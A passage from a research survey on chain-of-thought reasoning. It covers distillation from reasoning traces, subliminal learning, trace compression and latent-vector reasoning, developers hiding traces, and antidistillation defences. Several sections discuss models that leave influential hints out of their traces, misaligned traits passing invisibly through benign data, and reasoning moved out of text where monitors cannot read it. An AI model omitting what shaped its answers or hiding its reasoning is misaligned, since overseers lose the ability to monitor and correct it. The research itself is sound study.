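No kind of training was best in every case. On CoTemp and bAbI, students did about as well without any traces, so results on these questions are weak evidence about problems that a model has to work through in writing. Students trained on incorrect traces also did not consistently reason incorrectly. On MARCO, the student trained to cite wrong facts cited the right fact more often than the student trained on correct traces did.

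Bhambri and colleagues also trained students on R1's traces for CoTemp, and every student except Qwen3-8B gave its best answers after this training. Readers rated these traces between 3.3 and 3.5 out of 5 for how easy they were to follow and how well they explained the answer, while the short rule-based traces scored between 4.6 and 4.9. The traces that work best as training data may therefore be hard for people to read.

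### Are large models' traces meaningless?

*Position* (2025), a paper from the same research group, argues against describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. Valmeekam and colleagues make a more cautious claim, that the tokens do not necessarily have a meaning people can interpret. They still consider relying on the tokens for safety monitoring unwise in critical settings.

The maze results show that a model can learn to give correct answers after irrelevant text. The model trained on swapped traces had to find its path without relying on its trace, because the trace described a different maze. The results do not show how another model uses relevant text, and a model whose trace describes the right maze may well use it.

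The main result also did not carry over to a larger, pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops, using correct traces, swapped traces or paths alone. The traces were written in sentences. On mazes of the same type, the model found at least 98 percent of paths after each kind of training. On a less familiar type with long corridors, it found 99.3 percent after training on correct traces, 78.2 percent after paths alone and 76.6 percent after swapped traces. On one set of cave-like mazes, training on paths alone did best, with 61.5 percent, compared with 53.4 percent for correct traces and 38.1 percent for swapped traces.

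Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their main finding, because swapped traces still gave a large gain over the original model, which solved 1.3 percent of the familiar mazes. But training on paths alone gave an equal or larger gain on four of the five types of maze, so little of it can be attributed to the swapped traces. On the fifth type, both scores were below 1 percent. Incorrect traces no longer had an advantage on CoTemp when Bhambri and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter student. In Li and colleagues' test, steps from other problems lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 12 points.

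Some tasks also clearly require written steps. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer without its trace. On GSM8K it scored about 92 percent, close to the 94 percent with a full trace. On graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, it scored 12 percent, against 92 percent with a trace. The paper comes from the same group and repeats the claim that correct answers do not depend causally on correct traces. The result does not refute this claim, because a model can need a trace to answer correctly even when that trace is misleading.

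Tests of larger models provide evidence that the words themselves matter. When Lanham and colleagues changed a percentage in the written steps, the model calculated with the new figure. In METR's tests, another model could nearly always tell from a trace whether the model that wrote it had used a hidden clue. Neither result would be possible if the traces were as irrelevant as the swapped ones. Levy and colleagues distinguish the tokens that a model uses from the text that a person reads in them. The two evidently overlap in large models, but the maze experiments show that a model can give good answers without this overlap.

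### Subliminal learning

A student can also learn something from a text that no reader would find there. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
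2. Discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and 50.4 percent after training on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher biased towards wolves. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also occurs when the training data are code or chains of thought. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), the training data are a biased teacher's solutions to GSM8K problems.

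Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ_T. Let J describe how the model's outputs on some set of inputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

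Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

and therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

Whatever the inputs are about, the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction if that change affects the outputs at all. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment with small image classifiers. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, while the student learns only to copy some of the teacher's extra, unrelated outputs on random noise. The student still picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

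*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only a single training step from a shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the theorem's guarantee may fail once the teacher has moved far from that starting point.

The effect occurs in language models, but it depends on how they are trained and prompted. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA but not when they updated the whole model. It also weakened when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. In the wolf experiment, removing Qwen's default prompt at test time cut the rate from 50.4 to 12.9 percent. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they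 updated all the parameters of a small model, so the effect does not require LoRA.

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to a single direction in the model's internal vectors. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's vectors in this direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's vectors in nearly the same direction. When they removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, students almost stopped picking up the preference. This would also explain why a shared base model helps, since different models represent the same concept with different directions.

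Preferences can also transfer between models that do not share a base, though less often. Tang and colleagues counted a run as successful if the student's preference exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of runs succeeded, and the median gain among those runs was 35.3 percentage points. Between models of two different families, 14 percent succeeded and the median gain was 2.5 points. They also found transfer in on-policy distillation, where the teacher writes none of the text.

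Filtering out mentions of the trait cannot remove such a signal, and rewriting the data may not reliably remove it either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in one family of small models and 5 to 36 percent in another.

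### What later models could inherit

Developers often fine-tune new models on the output of earlier ones. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI sometimes does this and warns that later models may inherit chains of thought that are hard to monitor. The review gives no measurements of this effect.

A student model could learn to omit the reason for its answer simply by imitating its teacher. If a hint decided the teacher's answer but the trace does not mention the hint, fine-tuning trains the student to write similar traces. A filter that checks only final answers will not detect the omission, and STaR deliberately produced such traces by using hints.

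The experiments with damaged traces show that student models can copy defects as well as skills. Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, and the bAbI student trained on incorrect facts never cited a correct fact. These defects were in the content of the steps, which is a different fault from leaving out something that influenced the answer. Young's finding that a model's family predicts how often it mentions hints is consistent with models inheriting such omissions, but models in a family share much else in their training.

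Subliminal learning could pass on a habit even if developers removed every trace that showed it. The experiments described above mostly involve simple preferences, such as favourite animals. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studies a more serious case, in which a misaligned teacher passes on its behaviour through benign data. Neither kind of experiment tests whether a habit of leaving influences out of the chain of thought spreads this way. If it does, the risk should be greatest when a company trains successive versions from the same base model, and much smaller after a new pretraining run.

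A commenter on Redwood Research's review suggested that even without a flawed teacher, fine-tuning on another model's traces might teach a student that its reasoning should look presentable, so that it leaves out things it would otherwise have written. The commenter was unsure how much this matters in practice. Researchers could test for inherited omissions by training two copies of a model on traces with the same questions and answers, where only one set acknowledges the hints that influenced it. They could then compare how often each copy mentions new hints.

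## 2023 to 2026: reasoning is shortened or moved out of the text

Long reasoning traces are slow and expensive to generate, so developers have tried to get the same answers from less text. Rewarding brevity or training on condensed traces mostly removes redundant wording. Training a model to skip steps removes intermediate results, and replacing words with internal vectors removes the entire written record of the reasoning.

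### Rewards for shorter traces

A length penalty can be a single extra term in the reward. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 500 tokens" to each training problem and used GRPO with the reward

r = 1(answer is right) − α |n* − n|

Here n* is the requested length, n is the actual length, and α was 0.0003. Suppose the instruction asks for 500 tokens and the model makes two attempts:

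right answer in 4,000 tokens: 1 − 0.0003 × 3,500 = −0.05

wrong answer in 500 tokens: 0 − 0.0003 × 0 = 0

The wrong answer scores slightly higher, and GRPO magnifies the gap by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If these were the only two attempts, the wrong one would get an advantage of +1 and the right one −1. A right answer scores lower than a wrong one of exactly the requested length whenever it misses that length by more than 3,333 tokens (1/0.0003). Training responses could have at most about 4,000 tokens, so this can happen only when the requested length is near either end of Aggarwal and Welleck's range of 100 to 4,000.

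For a second version, which treats the requested length as a maximum, they multiplied the two terms:

r = 1(answer is right) × clip(α(n* − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

A wrong answer now always scores 0. A right answer that takes 4,000 tokens also scores 0, so a wrong answer can score as high as a right one but never higher.

The average length of the trained model's responses was within about 3 percent of the request on mathematics problems, but off by 20 to 40 percent on other subjects. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, the model scored 20 to 25 points higher than with budget forcing, the method from *s1* that cuts a trace off or inserts "Wait". The version with a maximum length matched a comparable model trained without length instructions. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean reasoning model trained with the same two rewards, using the exact-length reward for about 300 steps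 and the maximum-length reward for about 100.

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a reward that compares the lengths of attempts at the same problem. A right answer gains up to 0.5 for being the shortest attempt and loses up to 0.5 for being the longest. A wrong answer can lose points for length but cannot gain any for brevity. The penalty slowed training early on, so the developers introduced it later. They also tried fine-tuning the model on the shortest right answer out of eight, and averaging the parameters of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one. Their best short-reasoning results were 60.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 77.5 percent for the long-reasoning model, and 94.6 percent on the easier MATH-500, compared with 96.2 percent.

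A model can be trained to write shorter traces without losing accuracy. *O1-Pruner* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded solutions for being shorter than the original model's average on the same problem, and for being right where that model was often wrong. Across three sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions became 40.5 percent shorter, and its accuracy rose from 73.4 to 76.8 percent. A 32-billion-parameter model's solutions became 34.7 percent shorter, and its accuracy rose from 88.2 to 89.3 percent. Without the reward for correctness, the smaller model's accuracy still rose to 74.8 percent.

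Luo and colleagues, like Muennighoff and colleagues, argue that shorter solutions are more accurate on average, but Luo's data support this only for the smaller model. When its solutions were sorted into four bands by length, accuracy fell from 81.1 percent in the shortest band to 75.3 percent in the longest. The larger model was least accurate in its shortest band.

A length penalty applies to every token, whatever its content. When all attempts at a problem are correct, the accuracy rewards cancel out and only length affects how the attempts are ranked. A sentence disclosing that the model followed a hint is then penalized as much as a repeated calculation of the same length. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy, length and speed, but not which kinds of sentences disappeared.

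### Pruned and rewritten traces

Developers can also shorten the traces before training on them. Xia and colleagues, cited by Griot and colleagues, delete the least important tokens from a chain of thought and fine-tune a model on the rest. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on solutions to GSM8K-style problems, and both scored higher when the solutions contained only calculations, such as "10 ÷ 5 = 2", than when they contained full sentences. GPT-2 scored 44.1 and 34.8 percent respectively, and a Llama model with a billion parameters scored 61.6 and 54.1 percent.

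These models learned to write one calculation per step, so a reader still sees every intermediate result but has to work out what each number stands for. In 2022, LaMDA had instead written a single equation for the whole problem, which did not help it on GSM8K.

In *Compress-Distill*, Griot and colleagues also had two language models shorten the traces of their Qwen teacher and a second teacher while keeping the essential steps. The shortened traces averaged 8.6 to 21 percent of the original length. Students trained on them wrote outputs that were 3 to 19 times shorter, and training ran 2 to 7.6 times faster. But the original traces gave the highest accuracy in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 86.2 percent with the originals and 83.0 or 81.5 percent with the shortened traces, depending on which model had shortened them.

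Cutting the original traces to the length of the rewrites usually gave worse results for the smaller student models than using the rewrites, so rewriting preserves useful reasoning. The remaining drop in performance suggests that it also removes some. The rewriting models also had the answer and could leave out false starts, so the students were trained on a tidier account than the teacher had produced.

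### Training a model to skip steps

Researchers have also tried the harder task of training models to do the steps without writing them, starting with *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In that method, a teacher model writes out its steps, and a second model learns to predict the teacher's internal vectors from the question. A student model then uses these predictions to answer.

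Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that works better. They fine-tune a model on full solutions, then delete the written steps a little at a time while training continues. To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. It writes all numbers backwards, because the lowest digit is the easiest to work out first:

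full steps: 8 4 + 0 6 3, answer 8 0 4

one token removed: 4 + 0 6 3, answer 8 0 4

three tokens removed: 0 6 3, answer 8 0 4

all tokens removed: answer 8 0 4

If z₁ to z_m are the tokens of the written steps and y is the answer, the loss after t training steps is

L = − log p_θ(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x), with s = ⌊Δt/T⌋

where T is the number of training steps in one pass through the data and Δ is the number of tokens removed per pass. Deng and colleagues used Δ = 8; in a test on seven-digit numbers, training failed at 16. They remove tokens from the beginning, because the model can then spread the missing work over all the positions of the question. About 2 percent of the time, they remove extra tokens to prepare the model for the next stage.

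The table shows how often GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers, multiplied two numbers correctly.

| Training | 4 digits (%) | 5 digits (%) | 7 digits (%) | 9 digits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicting a teacher's vectors | 97 | 10 | – | – |
| Gradual removal of steps | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

The model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out 246 tokens of working, which made it 11 times faster. This is consistent with the depth limit of transformers. Multiplication belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that a fixed number of layers can handle, because the partial products do not depend on one another. The model also still writes its answer digit by digit. Training on answers alone must therefore have failed because the model did not find the method, even though it had enough layers to carry it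 out.

With 11-digit numbers, the model still needed to write some of its steps, but when it did, it kept over 70 percent accuracy at four times the speed. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 51 percent after gradual removal of the steps, 38 percent after training on answers alone, and 68 percent with written steps. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, gained almost nothing from gradual removal, scoring 31 percent, compared with 28 percent for answers alone and 74 percent with written steps.

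A reader who sees only "408" cannot check whether the model first computed 48 and 360. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this loss and suggest that probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal vectors, might recover these intermediate results.

### Removing the beginning of a trace

Kalwar and colleagues used masked self-distillation to train Qwen3-4B to answer without its reasoning trace, but the method can also remove only part of the trace. The teacher and student start as copies of the same model. The teacher receives the question and the first part of a finished trace, while the student receives only the question. The student writes a response, and on-policy distillation moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore learns to respond as if it were already partway through the problem, as the teacher is.

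Kalwar and colleagues trained the model on graphs that need three or four colours, then tested it on similar graphs, on two types of harder graph that need six colours, and on GSM8K. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training on graph colouring | 3–4 colours | 6 colours, first type | 6 colours, second type | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, full trace | 92 | 45 | 62 | 94 |
| Distillation, nothing masked | 92.3 | 46.7 | 65.7 | 92.6 |
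| Distillation, first 70 percent masked | 97.5 | 79.5 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| Distillation, whole trace masked | 11.5 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 87.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on solutions alone | 88.7 | 11.4 | 26.2 | 0 |

With 70 percent of the trace masked, the student far outperformed its teacher on the harder graphs while writing about half as much. Distillation without masking brought little improvement, so distillation alone does not explain the gain. However, the tests limited response length, and some of the gain may come from finishing within the limit.

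After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could colour familiar graphs without writing a reasoning trace, so its failure after distillation with the whole trace masked does not reflect a fixed limit. The solution itself leaves some room for working step by step, because it lists a colour for each point. However, the fine-tuned model failed on harder graphs, and on GSM8K it kept writing until it ran out of tokens.

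The savings from masking also carry over unevenly to other tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K problems with partial masking scored at most 87 percent on graph colouring, compared with 95.5 percent for the original model, and its responses were only about a fifth shorter.

Kalwar and colleagues write that the remaining traces seem disconnected, as if they began partway through the reasoning. A reader can follow the later steps but cannot see the earlier results those steps build on.

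### Tokens without content

Some methods replace the reasoning text with meaningless filler tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, found that transformers can learn to solve certain algorithmic problems with rows of dots in place of a chain of thought. According to the summary of this finding in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), by Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, filler works well on problems that split into many parallel parts but does not extend what a transformer can compute the way written steps do. Learning to use filler is also difficult. When the training data mixed filler with worked steps adapted to each problem, filler gave no improvement on the longer inputs.

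Large models can now benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3 to 35.6 percent on questions that require adding two remembered facts. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61 to 70 percent on questions about the position of a letter in a word it first had to work out. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect, since the model processes those tokens without access to the question. Readers can see how many filler tokens the model had for extra computation, but not what it computed.

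### Vectors in place of words

Unlike written steps, filler tokens do not carry results from one run of the model to the next. Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut, carries results forward without using words. Normally, a program converts the top layer's vector into probabilities, and only the chosen token enters the next run. If the model gives "6" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4, choosing "6" discards "5". Coconut instead feeds the whole vector into the next run, so the model can keep several possibilities open.

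Hao and colleagues use a training schedule like that of Deng and colleagues. They first train the model on full solutions, then replace the first written step with one or two vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. The loss covers only the remaining text, so it encourages vectors that help predict that text but doesn't require them to represent the deleted steps.

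Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic questions in which the model must find a path through a network of invented categories. The table shows the effects of the vectors and the training schedule separately.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Gradual removal, nothing in place of steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
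| Gradual removal, filler in place of steps | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Gradual removal, vectors in place of steps (Coconut) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Vectors from the start, no gradual removal | 14.4 | 76.1 |

On GSM8K, vectors clearly helped, though not as much as written steps. On ProsQA, Coconut beat written steps by almost 20 points, which Hao and colleagues attribute to searching several paths at once. But gradually removing the written steps without adding vectors did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from the training schedule. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computational capacity may not be what limits the model on this task.

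CODI trains a model with vectors in a single stage. The same model learns to solve each problem twice, once with written steps and once with six vectors. An extra loss term then makes its internal state just before the answer, at the colon in "The answer is:", similar in both cases. Shen, Yan and colleagues leave the last step out of the written solutions, because otherwise the model could copy the answer from it and the internal state would contain little about the reasoning. They give these GSM8K scores, in percent:

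| Training | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.1 | 30.9 |
| Gradual removal of steps | 30.1 | 19.0 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | – |
| CODI | 43.7 | 55.6 |
| Written steps | 44.1 | 61.6 |

With GPT-2, CODI was nearly as accurate as written reasoning and 2.7 times faster, but with the larger model it fell 6 points behind. In *LoRi*, Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) train the student to match the overall pattern of the teacher's internal states during reasoning, using compressed representations of both models' states. They report better results than earlier methods of this kind on Llama and Qwen models, especially on problems with many steps, but describe its accuracy as approaching that of written reasoning.

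The gap may reflect a trade-off. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that choosing a token commits the model to one path, which allows exact calculation but makes early mistakes harder to correct. Keeping several paths open is less useful for arithmetic, which depends on exact intermediate values.

Researchers have had some success translating these vectors back into words. The simplest way is to apply the conversion that Coconut skips and see which tokens get the highest probabilities. On a word problem, the first vector often corresponded to possible intermediate values. Hao and colleagues also made the model switch back to words partway through a ProsQA question. After one vector, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to one of four possible next categories. After two, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch, so it had evidently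 not committed to its first choice.

Decoding one of CODI's vectors into a list of likely tokens shows which words the vector resembles, but not all the information that later runs of the model use from it. Shen, Yan and colleagues' claim that decoding makes CODI's reasoning transparent is therefore too strong. The evidence also comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer and from problems with a few steps, for which researchers already know what values to look for.

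### Running the same layers repeatedly

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that can run some of its layers many times before it produces a token. Two layers turn the input into vectors e, four layers form the repeated block R, and two more convert the final state into probabilities. Starting from random numbers s₀, the model computes

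sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

for as many rounds as the user chooses. With 32 rounds, its 8 layers act like 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. During pretraining on 800 billion tokens, Geiping and colleagues varied the number of rounds at random so that the model would work with different amounts of computation. It needed no examples of written reasoning for this. Accuracy rose with more rounds, and it levelled off sooner on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions than on GSM8K.

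Extra rounds take time, as extra tokens do. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each round is another full pass through the repeated layers and that, in standard implementations, the memory for stored vectors also grows with the number of rounds.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that Huginn did much better on GSM8K when it wrote out its steps, scoring 24.87 and 38.13 percent on two measures, than when it relied on repeated layers alone. The paper also used two methods to translate the vectors from successive rounds into tokens on arithmetic problems. It found little evidence of an orderly sequence of intermediate results, though it does not rule one out. Geiping and colleagues had found that Huginn's vectors move in orbits when a prompt calls for numerical reasoning. These orbits may indicate that a calculation is under way, but an observer cannot tell from them which numbers the model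 is using or whether it has made a mistake.

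## 2024 to 2026: developers hide their traces to prevent copying

Unlike looped models, most commercial reasoning models write out their reasoning as text, but several leading developers hide that text from users, partly because it is good training data. A rival who sees only the answer to the tennis-ball problem, "11", learns one fact, while the trace also shows the method. On a hard problem, the trace can show which approaches failed and how the model recovered, which it may have learned to do only through expensive reinforcement learning.

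The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, lists the use of chains of thought among the most urgent forms of unauthorised copying.

### OpenAI's two reasons

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary written by a model instead of the raw chain of thought. According to Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, developers who paid for every reasoning token did not even get the summary.

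OpenAI gave two main reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought. The first was that it wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. For this to work, the model had to write freely, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users. It did not want to show users the unaligned text that might result. The second was competitive advantage, which Willison took to mean stopping other companies from training on o1's reasoning.

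The need to monitor a model's chain of thought is a reason not to train it, but it justifies hiding the text only if the developer is unwilling to publish it uncorrected. DeepSeek published R1's traces but also trained them to stay in one language and to be harmless, which suggests that developers do feel pressure to correct the traces they publish. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the chain of thought had disadvantages, and said it tried to compensate by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from it in the answer.

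Developers still differ in how much reasoning they show. Shen and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini typically show only final responses or brief summaries of the reasoning. The researchers could read the full traces of DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiMo models. Developers cannot hide an open-weight model's traces from people who run it themselves. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that Claude's summaries were the most concise and GPT-5 mini's the most verbose.

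### Accusations against Chinese developers

Since early 2025, when they accused DeepSeek, US companies have accused Chinese companies of copying their models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to replicate Gemini's reasoning.

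Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic objected to the false accounts and the breach of its terms, but called distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models.

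The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax's campaign targeted programming and tool use, while DeepSeek's much smaller one included requests designed to produce chain-of-thought training data. DeepSeek had trained its own distilled models on about 800,000 examples, and s1 had used only 1,000, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could matter.

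Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, made broader accusations against seven Chinese companies. It gave these figures for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
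| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic alleges that Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning to train three generations of Qwen models. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the responses as training data. It accuses SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company.

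The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made similar accusations in a joint advisory on Chinese developers' copying of American models. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

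The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so this could apply only to later versions. The advisory also states that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's report mentions Fable in only one distillation case, an attempt by Zhipu to copy the model's cybersecurity skills, which Zhipu abandoned.

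China has rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. These examples weaken the claim that only one side has trained on material without permission, but they don't show whether the accusations of copying are true.

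### Choosing tokens that teach badly

A developer that wants to show its traces can try to make them less useful for training. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) do this by changing how each token is sampled from the teacher model. They aim for tokens that are likely under the teacher but would make a student model trained on them worse at, say, mathematics. Since they do not know which student a copier will train, they use another model, called the proxy, in its place.

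Let θ be the proxy's parameters, p_θ(a) the probability it gives to token a, and ℓ its loss on a set of mathematics problems. If the proxy takes one small training step of size η on token a, its loss changes by

Δ(a) = ℓ(θ + η ∇log p_θ(a)) − ℓ(θ) ≈ η ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p_θ(a)

A positive Δ(a) means that learning the token does harm. Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long, but the dot product can also be read the other way round. It measures how much more likely the token becomes when the proxy's parameters move in the direction that makes it worse at mathematics. Savani and colleagues therefore make one slightly worse copy of the proxy, θ′ = θ + ε∇ℓ(θ), and compare the two:

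Δ̂(a) = (log p_θ′(a) − log p_θ(a)) / ε

Running both copies once scores every possible next token. The teacher then picks token a with a probability proportional to

exp( log p_T(a)/τ + λΔ̂(a) )

where p_T(a) is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, τ is 1, and the values of λΔ̂ are −0.5 and +0.5. The new probabilities are about 0.36 and 0.64, so the more harmful token becomes the likelier choice.

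In the test, the teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, the proxy was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama model. When the teacher was still 70 percent accurate, training on its traces made the student worse than not training on them. Raising the temperature alone harmed the student this much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent.

The defence can make a trace useless as an explanation. At a setting where the teacher's accuracy was 70.8 percent, its trace for a problem about a painter's sales contained repetitions of the word "fiber" and then a refusal to help with sales calculations, but the final response was still correct. At a milder setting, with 82 percent accuracy, another trace was readable apart from an arithmetic error and some odd wording at the end.

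Later work tries to avoid such obvious damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of a trace, so that the change is harder to detect. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of a defence should measure how fluent and usable the traces are, as well as the teacher's accuracy. But honest readers will probably also miss changes that a copier cannot detect.

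### Rewriting the finished trace

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher finish and then have a second language model rewrite its trace. If S and S′ are students trained on the original and rewritten traces, and T and T′ are the teacher before and after rewriting, the aim is

Acc(S) − Acc(S′) > δ

Acc(T) − Acc(T′) ≤ ε

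with a large δ and a small ε. In other words, the student should lose a lot of accuracy and the teacher very little.

In the most effective version, one model proposed instructions for rewriting the traces, and the researchers scored each instruction by how much it lowered the accuracy of proxy student models. Students trained on the resulting traces scored below 20 percent on both GSM8K and MATH, a reduction of up to 61.3 percent. Stronger students lost more accuracy, and paraphrasing the traces before training lowered accuracy further.

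The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 percent on GSM8K and 22 percent on MATH because the rewriting model, which had 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A leading developer protecting its best model cannot count on this benefit because it has no stronger model to make the corrections.

Ma and colleagues also rewrote traces to add a watermark, which is meant to prove copying rather than prevent it. They inserted an arbitrary association between two phrases into 10 percent of the traces, then checked whether a suspect model had learned it. With five test questions, they detected the watermark in every trial with an 8-billion-parameter Llama student and in 55 percent of trials with a 3-billion-parameter one, with no false alarms. With twenty questions, the detection rate for the smaller student rose to 99 percent.

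### What copiers can still learn

Both defences were designed to spoil ordinary fine-tuning, but a serious competitor would probably follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against this combination, at three strengths that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 percent of its original value. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions performed almost as well as one trained on normal traces, and better than one trained without distillation. Only the strongest version did lasting damage to students, and it left the teacher nearly useless. They think even a 10 percent loss would be too much for a commercial product. They did not test Ma and colleagues' rewriting, which may withstand reinforcement learning better.

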